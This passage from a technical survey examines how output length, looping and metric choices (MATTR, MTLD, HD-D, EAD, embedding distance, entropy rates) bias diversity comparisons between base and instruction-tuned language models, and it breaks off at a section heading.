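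Later studies with other designs support this finding. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) came close to an experiment on length by adding a length limit to the prompt, and lexical diversity scores improved substantially. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, found that the bias can enter training data. They reproduced the selection method of *Diverse Preference Optimization*, using an entropy-based score on pairs of short stories. The stories the method chose as more diverse were on average 50 words shorter than the ones it rejected. Across all pairs before selection, the difference was less than one word.

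Some researchers control output length before they measure diversity. *SPA* (2026) cuts every text to exactly 100 words. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead penalises changes in length during training, because some of its scores come from judge models and have no reliable length correction.

These studies show that length affects word-based scores, but they do not measure how much it contributes to the gap between base and aligned models. Cheng and colleagues argue that the scores are unfair to aligned models because these models usually write longer texts. When aligned models write shorter texts, as Llama-3.1-8B did on story writing in the same study, the scores are biased in their favour. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the output lengths in each comparison.

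### When a base model loops or runs on

A base model can also score too low, because base models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the token limit, or finish an answer and continue with unrelated text. Hu (2026) reports an extreme case in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*. In runs of 2,048 tokens each, the base model Llama-3.1-8B fell into a short cycle and used only 45 different tokens, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version trained further on the output of a reasoning model, used 311. Their distinct-1 scores were 0.02 and 0.15.

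Hu used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and makes loops more common. It also produces the same output every time for a given prompt, so these runs cannot measure per-prompt diversity. Some further-trained models looped too. Two of the five, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, were each the most repetitive model on one of the nine prompts.

Loops also occur outside greedy decoding. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text, often with long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of all generations. The rate varied widely between model families, with 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports little looping in several instruction-tuned models but a return of severe looping in reasoning models. An aligned reasoning model can therefore loop as a base model does.

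A single output that loops can dominate a pooled score. Suppose one of the base model's ten 100-word outputs in the earlier example instead repeats the same 45 words until it reaches 2,048 words. Distinct-1 falls from 0.63 to 0.21 when computed on the pooled outputs, but only from 0.95 to 0.86 when computed on each output and averaged. The compression ratio, in the form where higher means less diverse, would rise steeply because gzip reduces the repeated text to almost nothing. Yet the other nine outputs are as varied as before, and the tenth does not resemble them.

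If all ten outputs repeated the same 45 words up to the limit, per-prompt diversity really would be low, and pooled distinct-1 would be about 0.002. If each output repeated a different set of 45 words, pooled distinct-1 would still be only about 0.02, although the outputs would have little in common. Self-BLEU separates the two cases far more clearly because it measures phrase overlap between the outputs. It would be close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second.

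Short outputs raise a base model's distinct-n and loops lower it. These errors can partly cancel, so an ordinary score doesn't rule out either one. The experimenter should check what share of each model's outputs reached the token limit and look for long repeated phrases. Deleting the looped outputs could introduce selection bias by removing more from one model than from the other. It is safer to report the score with and without them and to state how many each model produced.

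## Lexical indices corrected for length, and where the corrections fail

Researchers who study language learning have long needed a measure of vocabulary that does not penalise people for writing more, so they correct the type-token ratio, their name for the distinct-1 of a single text. Studies of language models now use several of these corrected versions, alongside EAD, which comes from research on dialogue systems.

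Below, N is the number of words in a text, U is the number of different words, and w is the number of words in the window or sample that an index uses. This twelve-word text serves as an example:

The rain fell and the river rose and the old bridge fell.

It contains "the" three times, "fell" and "and" twice each, and five other words once each. U is therefore 8, and the type-token ratio is 8/12, or 0.67.

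### MATTR and MTLD

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) slides a window of w words along the text one word at a time, takes the type-token ratio of each window and averages the results. With w = 5, the example has eight windows, from "the rain fell and the" to "and the old bridge fell". They contain 4, 5, 5, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5 different words, so MATTR is 37/40, or 0.925.

A longer text has more windows but not larger ones, which is why Covington's *MATTR User Manual* (2007) describes the method as independent of text length. The score depends on the window size, w, because larger windows contain more repetition. Language-learning studies usually set w to 50, while the *MATTR* function in the R package koRpus defaults to 100, so MATTR values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same w.

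MATTR also gives less weight to words near the ends of a text. The first word falls in only one window, while a word in the middle can fall in w windows. In a 100-word output with w = 50, only the two middle words get full weight. Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, uses an artificial 200-word text to show how large the effect can be. In this text, 48 words occur once each and one other word fills the remaining 152 places. MATTR is 0.338 when the 48 rare words are in the middle, 0.176 when they are all at one end, and 0.10 when half are at each end. Real texts are less extreme, but in 180 texts by learners of Italian, Bestgen found that words used only once cluster at the ends of some texts and in the middle of others.

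The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) fixes the ratio and measures a length. It reads from the start of the text and closes a segment when the type-token ratio falls below 0.72, with a minimum of ten words per segment. The leftover words at the end count as a fraction of a segment:

fraction = (1 − type-token ratio of the leftover words) / (1 − 0.72)

The score is N divided by the number of segments, averaged over a forward and a backward reading. In the example, the first ten words contain seven different words, a ratio of 0.70, so the segment closes there. The leftover "bridge fell" has no repetition, so it counts as zero segments, and the forward score is 12/1 = 12. The backward reading also gives 12.

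The leftover fraction makes MTLD unstable for short outputs. Suppose the first segment of a 60-word output ends at word 45. If the last 15 words are all different, the forward score is 60. If one of them repeats another, the fraction is 0.24 and the score drops to 48. This error affects varied texts most because they have the fewest complete segments.

### vocd-D and HD-D

The index vocd-D draws many random samples of 35 to 50 words from a text and records how the average type-token ratio falls as the sample size s grows. It then finds the value of D for which this curve fits best:

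type-token ratio = (D/s) × (√(1 + 2s/D) − 1)

A higher D means a more varied vocabulary. Because the samples are random, two runs on the same text can give slightly different values. Philip McCarthy and Scott Jarvis showed in 2007 that vocd-D approximates a quantity that can be calculated exactly, which they named HD-D after the hypergeometric distribution. *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* (Bestgen, 2024) reports that studies consistently find very high correlations between the two, usually well above 0.90, so there is little reason to prefer vocd-D.

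HD-D is the type-token ratio that a random sample of w words from the text would have on average. If a word occurs f times, a sample misses it with probability C(N − f, w)/C(N, w), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The index adds up the chances of including each different word and divides by w:

HD-D = (1/w) × Σ (1 − C(N − f, w)/C(N, w))

With w = 5, a random sample from the example includes a given word with probability 0.417 if the word occurs once, 0.682 if it occurs twice, and 0.841 if it occurs three times. The expected number of distinct words in the sample is 5 × 0.417 + 2 × 0.682 + 0.841 = 4.29, and dividing by 5 gives an HD-D of 0.858. MATTR was higher at the same w because no window of five consecutive words contains both uses of "fell", but a random sample can.

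The usual value of w is 42. In *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices*, Kyle, Sung and colleagues (2023) describe HD-D as the sum without the division by w, so published values for the same text can differ by a factor of 42.

The choice of w can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that text A has 60 words that occur once and one word that occurs 40 times, while text B has 25 words that occur four times each. With w = 10, HD-D is 0.70 for A and 0.87 for B. With w = 50, it is 0.62 for A and 0.47 for B. Small samples mostly reflect the common words, and larger ones give more weight to the rare words. When Bestgen varied the settings of HD-D, MATTR and MTLD on learners' essays, the changes reversed the order of some essays under each index. The effect on conclusions was modest, however. In one set of essays, the correlation between HD-D and essay quality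 ranged from 0.29 to 0.34 depending on the setting.

### The Maas index

The Maas index has no window or sample. It assumes that the gap between log N and log U grows with the square of log N:

Maas = (log N − log U) / (log N)²

A higher value means less diversity. The value depends on the base of the logarithm, which papers do not always state. The example scores 0.151 with base 10 and 0.066 with natural logarithms.

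### Repetition beyond the window

MATTR and MTLD miss repetition between distant parts of a text. The next table gives the scores for the example and for the same sentence written twice.

| Index | Sentence once | Sentence twice |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| MATTR, w = 5 | 0.925 | 0.910 |
| MTLD | 12 | 12 |
| HD-D, w = 5 | 0.858 | 0.794 |
| Maas, base 10 (higher means less diverse) | 0.151 | 0.250 |

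This is a serious weakness when a base model loops. The earlier output that repeats the same 45 different words until it reaches 2,048 words has an MATTR of 0.90, because every window of 50 words contains 45 different ones. Its MTLD is 64. Kyle and colleagues found averages of 0.685 and 38.7 in 1,281 interviews with Japanese learners of English, so the looping output would look more varied than the average interview. With w = 42, its HD-D is about 0.66, compared with 1.0 for a single pass through the 45 words, so HD-D reflects the loop but understates it.

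### What validation studies found

Most validation studies take a text, make shorter versions of it, and check whether the score changes. Kyle and colleagues kept the first 400 words of 793 interviews and divided them into sections of every length from 50 to 400 words, in steps of five. They averaged the scores of the sections at each length and correlated them with section length:

| Index | Correlation with length, 50 to 400 words | Correlation with length, 50 to 115 words |
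|---|---|---|
| MATTR, w = 50 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| MTLD | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| Maas | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| HD-D | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.87 | 0.75 (published without its sign) |

MATTR and MTLD were stable at every length tested. Maas was stable for texts of at least 120 words, if the texts being compared differed in length by no more than about 65 words. Kyle and colleagues advise against using HD-D for interviews of this kind.

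They also summarise two earlier studies. Zenker and Kyle (2021) divided 4,542 learner essays into sections of 50 to 200 words and found MATTR the most stable of nine indices. Koizumi and In'nami (2012) studied only 38 speakers and found that MTLD stabilised at 100 words, so the stability of MTLD at 50 words is less certain.

Bestgen's 2024 study disputes the finding on HD-D. If the end of an essay repeats its introduction, HD-D counts that repetition in the whole essay but not when the essay is cut into sections, so the score may change with length because the sections contain different repetitions. Bestgen therefore also made shorter versions that covered the whole essay, by taking one word at random from each group of two, three or four. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, agreement between lengths for HD-D was at least 0.9993 in six of eight tests, and lower when Bestgen divided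 the essays into sections. Agreement was mostly above 0.90 for MATTR and MTLD, and very poor for Maas.

This result for HD-D is almost guaranteed because the index is an average over random samples of words. It shows that HD-D does not change when words are removed at random, but a model that writes a longer answer may move on to new subjects, and a sample of 42 words spread over more subjects will contain fewer repeats. This may be why HD-D rose with length in the interviews. An aligned model could score higher for the same reason if it writes 300 words where the base model writes 100. Someone interested in the vocabulary of the whole answer could accept that gain as real, but HD-D would not show how the models differ at equal length.

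The two studies measure different things for Maas. A correlation over many texts can be near zero when some scores rise with length while others fall, but Bestgen's agreement measure also counts those individual changes. Maas is therefore a poor choice for comparing single outputs, even above 120 words.

All of this evidence comes from language learners. Deshpande and colleagues correlated several of these indices with an entropy-based score on stories written by language models. The uncorrected type-token ratio had the strongest correlation, at only 0.20, and Maas had −0.11. Correcting a word-based index for length does not make it a measure of the model's uncertainty. Deshpande and colleagues also devised their own length-adjusted score, Diversity Decile.

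Readers do not fully discount length when they judge diversity. Kyle, Crossley and Jarvis (2021), in *Assessing the Validity of Lexical Diversity Indices Using Direct Judgements*, asked people to rate the diversity of texts. Abundance, the number of different words, predicted the ratings better than text length or variety did. An index that removes the effect of length may therefore remove part of what readers mean by a rich vocabulary.

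### How EAD works

EAD divides U by the number of different words expected from uniform random draws. Liu and colleagues chose this count because the one for real language would require the probability that each word in the vocabulary never appears anywhere in the outputs, and there is no efficient way to get it. Their hypothesis is that real text falls short of this upper bound by roughly the same proportion at every length. The formula for random draws in the previous section then gives:

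EAD = U / (V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^N))

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, and N is the total number of words in the pooled outputs.

How much EAD corrects for length depends on the ratio of text length N to vocabulary size V. When N is far below V, few uniform draws repeat a word, so the denominator is almost N and EAD is almost distinct-1. When N is far above V, the denominator is almost V, so EAD is almost U/V, where U is the number of distinct words. This ratio cannot fall as the text grows.

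The table shows each score as a share of its value at 1,000 words, for a source whose vocabulary follows Heaps' law with β = 0.6. V is 30,522, the value Liu and colleagues use.

| Words in the pooled outputs | Distinct-1 | EAD |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 30,000 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 300,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

If the base model writes ten outputs of 100 words and the aligned model writes ten of 300, both from this same source, the aligned model looks 36% less diverse by Distinct-1 and 33% less diverse by EAD, so almost all of the length effect remains. On a pool of several hundred thousand words, EAD would instead make the model that wrote more look more diverse.

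### The evidence for EAD

Liu and colleagues also used EAD to score their sets of 2,000 sentences, which contain 20,000 words when each sentence has 10 words and 100,000 when each has 50. In the table, EAD stops falling and starts to rise in this range, so it changes much less than distinct-1 does. That fits their finding that EAD held steady on the film subtitles, but the finding is weak evidence of how EAD behaves on the few thousand words in a typical set of outputs for one prompt.

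The artificial sentences that Liu and colleagues tested are even weaker evidence that the correction works, because they come from a distribution that gives nearly every word in the vocabulary the same probability, as EAD assumes. If EAD stays constant across lengths on these sentences, that confirms the algebra but doesn't show that the correction suits real language. On Twitter data, EAD fell for longer texts, perhaps because the character limit makes people pack more into each message. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend plotting EAD against length on the training data before using the metric.

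They also compared both scores with human ratings of ten dialogue systems on two datasets. Crowdworkers rated groups of 15 responses from each system:

| Correlation with human ratings | DailyDialog, distinct-1 | DailyDialog, EAD | OpenSubtitles, distinct-1 | OpenSubtitles, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Spearman | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Kendall | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

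EAD did better on every measure, but with only ten systems, most of these differences are too small to be informative. The test was a weak check on the length correction, because average response length ranged only from 8.3 to 11.3 words on DailyDialog and from 8.1 to 9.2 on OpenSubtitles. The workers were also instructed not to count different words, because new words are harder to add in a longer sentence, which asked them to make the kind of adjustment that EAD makes.

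### Which vocabulary size to use

When N is much smaller than V, the expected number of different tokens is about N − N²/(2V). For a text of N = 500 tokens and a vocabulary of V = 100,000, the expected number is 498.75, so EAD is only 0.25% higher than distinct-1. A distinct-1 of 0.600 becomes an EAD of 0.6015. For ten pooled outputs of 300 tokens each, the adjustment is 1.5%.

The value 30,522 is the vocabulary size of BERT, an encoder model. Liu and colleagues recommend it as a common standard, or a count of the words in the dataset for studies of a single dataset. They add that V makes little difference above about 30,000. This is true for small pools of text, where EAD hardly corrects anything, but not for their own data. On DailyDialog, one system produced about 54,000 tokens and had a published distinct-1 of 2.38 (on a scale of 0 to 100) and an EAD of 5.09. With V = 100,000, its EAD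 would have been about 3.1.

The Hugging Face implementation has no default for the vocabulary size V, so users have to supply either a value or a dataset from which to compute it. Scores from the same code on the same outputs can therefore differ between papers.

Applying EAD to sequences of more than one word requires choosing a value for V in the formula. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion ordered pairs. If V is the number of possible pairs, the correction raises the score for 5,000 word pairs by only 0.000025%, so EAD is practically the same as distinct-2. If V stays at 100,000, the correction is 2.5%, but this means assuming that only 100,000 different pairs exist. Wang and colleagues include versions of EAD for different n among their 11 diversity scores, with ten outputs per prompt. In a study of this size, EAD gives little protection against differences in length with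 either value of V.

A paper that cites EAD as its control for length should therefore report V, N and the number of outputs in each pool. Readers can then estimate the adjustment as N/(2V). If it is only a few percent, EAD should be read as cautiously as distinct-n. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, found that EAD rose on Olmo 3's stories. If their 16 outputs per prompt averaged 500 tokens, the adjustment with V = 100,000 would be about 4%, so using EAD does not by itself rule out an effect of length.

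### A correct score for one text says nothing about the others

MATTR, MTLD, vocd-D, HD-D and Maas measure diversity within a single text. Ten identical copies of a story get the same average score as one copy, so a base and an aligned model could score the same on these indices even if one gives much more varied responses to the same prompt.

Joining the ten outputs before scoring them does not solve the problem. A 50-word MATTR window detects repetition between outputs only where it spans the boundary between two of them, so the result depends on their order. HD-D covers the whole pool but falls only slightly when outputs repeat. If a model produces the same output of 100 different words ten times, HD-D with w = 42 is 0.83, compared with 1.0 if the ten outputs shared no words. Distinct-1 falls from 1.0 to 0.10 in the same comparison.

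EAD works on pooled outputs, and in this example it also falls to about 0.10. But like distinct-n, it mixes repetition within outputs with repetition between them. A study of per-prompt diversity therefore needs a score that compares outputs with each other, and can use the indices below to describe the wording within each output.

| Index | Usable length range | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| MATTR | At least w words; stable from 50 to 400 words with w = 50 | The window size, and how many outputs were too short for it |
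| MTLD | Safest from 100 words | The threshold, the treatment of leftover words, and the number of complete segments |
| vocd-D | At least 50 words | The number of runs averaged; HD-D is usually preferable |
| HD-D | At least w words, usually 42; caution when lengths differ greatly | Results for several values of w, and whether the sum was divided by w |
| Maas | From 120 words, for texts of similar length; unreliable for single outputs | The base of the logarithm, and that higher means less diverse |
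| EAD | No fixed minimum, but the adjustment is below 5% when N is less than a tenth of V | V, N, the length of the word sequences, the outputs in each pool, and plain distinct-n alongside |

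## How length enters embedding-based and entropy-based scores

Length affects embedding distance and entropy too, but the corrections for word-based scores do not apply to them because neither counts repeated words. An encoder has to fit long and short texts into vectors of the same size, and an entropy score depends on whether it sums uncertainty over an output or averages it per token.

### Why long texts get similar embeddings

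A typical encoder turns every text into the same number of values, such as 768, whether the text has 10 words or 1,000. It computes a vector for each token and then combines the vectors, often by averaging them (mean pooling). Averaging keeps the features that many texts share but partly cancels out those of single sentences. Outputs for one prompt already have much in common because they use the topic words of the request.

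A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that an output has m sentences and its embedding is the average of m sentence vectors, each of length 1. Two sentences from the same output have a cosine similarity of a, and two from different outputs have a similarity of b. The similarity of two outputs is then

similarity = m × b / (1 + (m − 1) × a)

With b = 0.2, the distance between outputs (1 minus the similarity) is:

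| Sentences per output | All outputs mix the same subjects (a = 0.2) | Each output has its own theme (a = 0.5) | Each output repeats one sentence (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The similarity between individual sentences never changes, but the distance between outputs falls by almost four fifths in the first column. Part of that fall is reasonable, since two long answers that cover the same subjects have similar content overall.

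Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, that averaging each vector in a set with others drawn at random lowers the expected mean pairwise distance, and that averaging in more vectors lowers it further. They also tested real encoders on sentences from scientific abstracts, which they lengthened by repeating the sentence, adding the sentences that followed it, or adding random sentences from the collection. With the encoder bge-large, going from one sentence to ten reduced the distance about three times as much with random sentences as with repetition. Adding the sentences that followed the original had an intermediate effect.

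The calculation above predicts no fall for repetition, but Gao and colleagues measured a small one, which suggests that length has a further effect. *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributes this effect to attention, the mechanism that mixes information between tokens. In longer inputs, attention smooths away more of the differences between tokens.

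Length may therefore reduce embedding distance more for an aligned model's answers that cover several points than for a base model's repetitive text of the same length. These effects also affect the Vendi score when it uses the same embeddings.

### What measurements show

The size of the effect depends heavily on the encoder. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and embedded the first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words of each. Converted to distances, their results were:

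| Encoder | Mean pairwise distance, 10 words | Mean pairwise distance, 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, not trained to compare texts | 0.096 | 0.032 |
| BGE, trained to compare texts | 0.548 | 0.388 |
| mpnet, trained to compare texts | 0.849 to 0.875 at all lengths | No steady trend |

The distance fell by two thirds with DeBERTa and by 29% with BGE. The later words of a comment also add new content, so this test isolates length less strictly than repeating a sentence does. The direction of the effect can also change with the kind of text. On Stack Exchange answers, the distance stayed nearly the same at every length with BGE and rose with length up to about 40 words with mpnet.

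Encoders also have a maximum input length and ignore everything after it. Liu and Shu used a limit of 256 tokens for DeBERTa, which would cover only the first 23% of a 1,120-token story. The score would not reflect differences or similarities that appear later in the stories, such as a shared ending.

Liu and Shu also offer a way to estimate how much of a result could come from length alone. An earlier study by Liu found that comments by conservative Reddit users became more alike after late 2022, relative to those by liberal users. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed any link to topic, author or date, and repeated the analysis. The random comments reproduced 81% of the effect.

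An experimenter could apply this test to two language models by pooling all their outputs and replacing each one with a random output of similar length from the pool. Any remaining gap in diversity scores would come from length. The estimate would be rough because outputs for different prompts have less in common than outputs for the same prompt.

When embeddings are all too similar, researchers commonly centre them by subtracting the average embedding from every vector. They often then rescale the vectors to length 1, and this rescaling can reverse a real difference. Liu and Shu showed this with 293 short stories from an experiment on AI-assisted writing. With all three encoders, stories by writers who had seen one AI-generated idea were more alike than stories by unaided writers, but appeared less alike after centring and rescaling. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the average, so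 subtracting it left short vectors, and rescaling magnified the small differences between them.

An aligned model could look more diverse than it is for the same reason if its outputs are closer to the average than the base model's are. Liu and Shu recommend measures that avoid rescaling, such as the squared distance between each text and the average of its own group, computed among texts of similar length.

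### Total entropy and entropy per token

Let N be the length of an output, which varies from one sample to the next, and let Y be its text. For a given prompt, the chain rule of entropy splits the total uncertainty into two parts:

H(N, Y) = H(N) + H(Y given N)

The entropy of a model's complete outputs is the uncertainty about their length plus the uncertainty about the text among outputs of the same length. Cheng and colleagues call this total "canopy entropy" and show that it equals the sum of the next-token entropies along an output, averaged over outputs. Its exponential is the effective number of different complete outputs.

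Dividing total entropy by length gives the entropy per token, or entropy rate, which can fall even when the range of outputs stays the same. Suppose a model's answers are all 300 tokens long and have a total entropy of 300 nats. The entropy rate is 1 nat per token and the branching factor is 2.7. If training adds the same 200-token disclaimer to every answer, the number of possible answers and the total entropy stay the same, but the rate falls to 0.6 and the branching factor to 1.8.

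Total entropy has the opposite weakness. If the additional 200 tokens instead have an entropy of 0.5 each, they add 100 to the total, even when they only vary the wording. Total entropy is suited to measuring how many different complete outputs a model can produce, and entropy per token to measuring how open the choice of each token is.

Entropy per token also depends on length, because it usually declines as a text goes on. Yang and colleagues tested the cause by replacing the beginning of an output with random tokens and letting the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again, in both base and aligned models. They conclude that entropy declines because the model conditions on its own text, so a model that writes more tends to have a lower average entropy.

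Comparing models at the same position in the output avoids the distortion from length. Yang and colleagues found branching factors of up to about 12 for base models at the start of the output, compared with 1.2 for their aligned versions, and length cannot explain a gap that early.

### Branching factor and generation perplexity

There are two ways to average entropy per token when outputs differ in length:

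branching factor = exp(average over outputs of (entropy of the output / its length))

generation perplexity = exp(total entropy / average length)

The branching factor gives every output the same weight. Generation perplexity gives every token the same weight, so long outputs count for more. (In their formal definition of the branching factor, Cheng and colleagues leave out the uncertainty about when to stop, but their estimates include it.)

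They illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that writes two kinds of text. Half the time it writes 2 words, each chosen from 100 equally likely options. The other half, it writes 10 words, each chosen from 2 options. The average length is 6 words, and the scores are:

branching factor = exp(½ × ln 100 + ½ × ln 2) = 14.1

total entropy = ln 2 + ½ × 2 × ln 100 + ½ × 10 × ln 2 = 8.76

generation perplexity = exp(8.76 / 6) = 4.3

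The ln 2 at the start of the total is the uncertainty about which length the model will choose. Now add a second model that always writes 6 words and chooses each from 6 equally likely options:

| Score | First model (2 or 10 words) | Second model (always 6 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Branching factor | 14.1 | 6.0 |
| Generation perplexity | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Total entropy | 8.76 | 10.75 |
| Effective number of complete outputs | 6,400 | 46,656 |

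The first model is more diverse by branching factor, but the second is more diverse by the other scores. The few short texts with many options raise the first model's branching factor, although most of the model's words come from long texts with few options.

Published branching factors can also differ in how they are averaged over prompts. Yang and colleagues calculate a branching factor for each prompt and average the results, while Cheng and colleagues average the entropy rates over all prompts before taking the exponential. For two prompts with branching factors of 2 and 8, the first method gives 5 and the second gives 4.

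### What instruction tuning changed in three model families

The story-writing results described earlier come from a larger comparison by Cheng and colleagues, who tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematical word problems, coding, sentence completion and story writing. For each task, they generated 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts at T = 1, sampling each token from the 100 most likely (top-k = 100) and stopping outputs at 4,000 tokens. No model reached this cap in more than 4.3% of its outputs for any task.

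Each table cell gives the base model's value, then the tuned model's. The last column is the correlation between an output's length and its entropy per token.

| Task | Model | Branching factor | Total entropy | Length–entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen | 1.23 → 1.16 | 55.7 → 40.5 | −0.02 → 0.09 |
| Mathematics | Llama | 5.31 → 1.51 | 458 → 108 | −0.27 → 0.38 |
| Mathematics | Gemma | 4.98 → 1.15 | 487 → 56.7 | −0.13 → 0.23 |
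| Coding | Qwen | 2.08 → 1.21 | 207 → 81.2 | −0.41 → 0.61 |
| Coding | Llama | 4.96 → 1.27 | 326 → 126 | −0.38 → 0.26 |
| Coding | Gemma | 3.24 → 1.04 | 492 → 16.2 | −0.27 → 0.40 |
| Sentence completion | Qwen | 4.20 → 1.55 | 826 → 112 | 0.06 → 0.52 |
| Sentence completion | Llama | 7.80 → 2.53 | 969 → 188 | −0.26 → −0.29 |
| Sentence completion | Gemma | 9.49 → 1.71 | 1,084 → 513 | −0.23 → 0.15 |
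| Stories | Qwen | 4.03 → 2.11 | 445 → 454 | −0.27 → 0.16 |
| Stories | Llama | 8.24 → 3.07 | 1,320 → 471 | −0.24 → −0.13 |
| Stories | Gemma | 8.68 → 2.16 | 692 → 892 | −0.17 → −0.02 |

The branching factor and generation perplexity fell in all 12 comparisons. Total entropy fell in ten, but on stories it rose by 29% for Gemma and by 2% for Qwen. Qwen's rise is indistinguishable from zero because its standard error was 3.5 percentage points.

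Gemma's increase in entropy after tuning depends on how many tokens the model can choose from. When Cheng and colleagues raised that number from 100 to 5,000, the total entropy of Gemma's stories rose from 692 to 878 for the base model, but only from 892 to 917 for the tuned one. The increase due to tuning shrank to 4%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points, and Qwen's 2% rise became a 25% fall. In both families, the 100-token limit had left out more of the base model's uncertainty than the tuned model's.

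In another repeat, each prompt included five examples with answers. The example stories were short, so the tuned models wrote less, and total entropy fell in all 12 comparisons. The branching factor also fell in all 12 comparisons in both repeats. The evidence that tuning reduces the number of options per token is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can enlarge the whole range of outputs.

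However, the base and tuned models were not always doing the same task. When one prompt asked for a creative solution to an overworked student's problem, Gemma's base model continued the prompt by explaining how the solution would be judged, and Llama's asked what steps the student should take. Base models often returned an empty reply when a coding prompt ended with a marker closing a block of code, so Cheng and colleagues removed the marker. On some sentence-completion prompts, the tuned models commented on the unfinished sentence or asked what the user wanted instead of completing it. Part of a base model's entropy may therefore come from uncertainty about what kind of text to write rather than from a wider range of answers.

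### Do longer outputs stay varied?

Cheng and colleagues calculated the length–entropy correlation across the 100 outputs for each prompt, then averaged it over prompts. A negative value means that longer outputs tend to have less uncertainty per token. Tuning raised the correlation in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception, Llama on sentence completion, changed by only −0.03, about the size of its standard error. Two rank-based correlations rose in all 12. With five examples in the prompt, however, the original correlation rose in only nine.

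Cheng and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that longer outputs from tuned models remain informative instead of becoming redundant. The correlation doesn't fully support this interpretation, because it compares separate outputs and does not track uncertainty within a single output. If a base model's longest outputs are mostly loops, they alone could make the correlation negative.

### From token uncertainty to differences in content

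Cheng and colleagues also tested whether higher entropy per token goes with more varied content. They calculated the mean pairwise embedding distance for each of the 2,400 combinations of model and prompt, then fitted a regression to predict it. The predictors included the entropy rate, whether the model was tuned, the task, and the average output length. They modeled length with splines, which are flexible curves, because its relationship with distance was not linear. The regression also allowed the effects of entropy and length to differ between base and tuned models.

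The main effect of tuning was −0.325 on the log-odds scale. The slope for entropy rate was 0.69 for base models and 2.01 for tuned ones, per standard deviation. The next table converts these coefficients to predicted distances for sentence completion, with the length terms at zero:

| Entropy rate | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.23 |
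| One standard deviation above average | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that tuned models turn token uncertainty into differences in content more efficiently. But the steeper slope also makes distance fall faster as entropy drops, and most tuned models have low entropy. The average entropy rate in the study corresponds to a branching factor of about 2.7, and the only tuned model above that in the earlier table is Llama on stories.

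The difference in slopes could also arise without any change in efficiency. If distance rises steeply with entropy at first and then levels off, a straight-line fit will be steeper for the tuned models because they occupy the lower part of the curve.

Tuned models had a steeper slope in every alternative analysis, but the size of the difference varied. When a language model judged which outputs had the same meaning, the slopes were 0.66 for base models and 1.10 for tuned models, a much smaller ratio than with embeddings. The negative main effect was less robust, and shrank to −0.18 (p = 0.07) with the choice of 5,000 tokens.

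Cheng and colleagues describe their framework as "descriptive rather than causal". Their regression controls for realised length, which carries risks, and for entropy rate, which tuning also changes. The −0.325 figure applies only at the average entropy rate and one reference length, and is not the diversity gap that remains after controlling for length.

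## Equalising length by truncation, matching and regression

If the question calls for a comparison at equal length, the experimenter can control length before generation, with stopping rules and prompts, or afterwards, by cutting, selecting or statistically adjusting the outputs. Each method keeps some parts of the outputs and loses others, so two methods can give opposite results on the same data.

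### Stopping rules and token caps

Experimenters often set a stop string, such as a line break, to keep a base model from running on after its answer. The software ends the output when the model generates that string.

A stop string can end a response before the model has answered. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark that stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 generated a line break in its reasoning, before any answer, so its responses were empty and it scored 0.0%. Without the stop string it scored 85.9%. In a diversity comparison, the empty responses would be identical and the model would seem to have no diversity. It is safer to let both models finish their responses and then truncate them all by the same rule, although this means paying for text that the experimenter discards.

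Free generation still needs a token cap. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) set one from a trial run in which a base model answered 500 problems eight times each. It took the 99th percentile of length among the correct answers in each group of problems, multiplied the largest of these values by 1.25 and rounded up, which gave 4,352 tokens. Using only correct answers prevents run-on text from inflating the cap. Stories have no correct answer, so an experimenter could instead set the cap from outputs that ended on their own, using whichever model writes more.

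*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends using a separate calibration sample to set the length cap, raising it until almost no output reaches it and the score levels off. It also recommends publishing the cap, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of outputs that reached the cap and the stopping conditions.

A high cap uses more computing time because every looping output runs to the limit. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), 31 of 45,000 responses reached a cap of 65,536 tokens. Of those, 25 ended with at least 4,096 tokens of exact repetition, so a higher cap would mostly have produced more repetition.

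### Making the texts comparable

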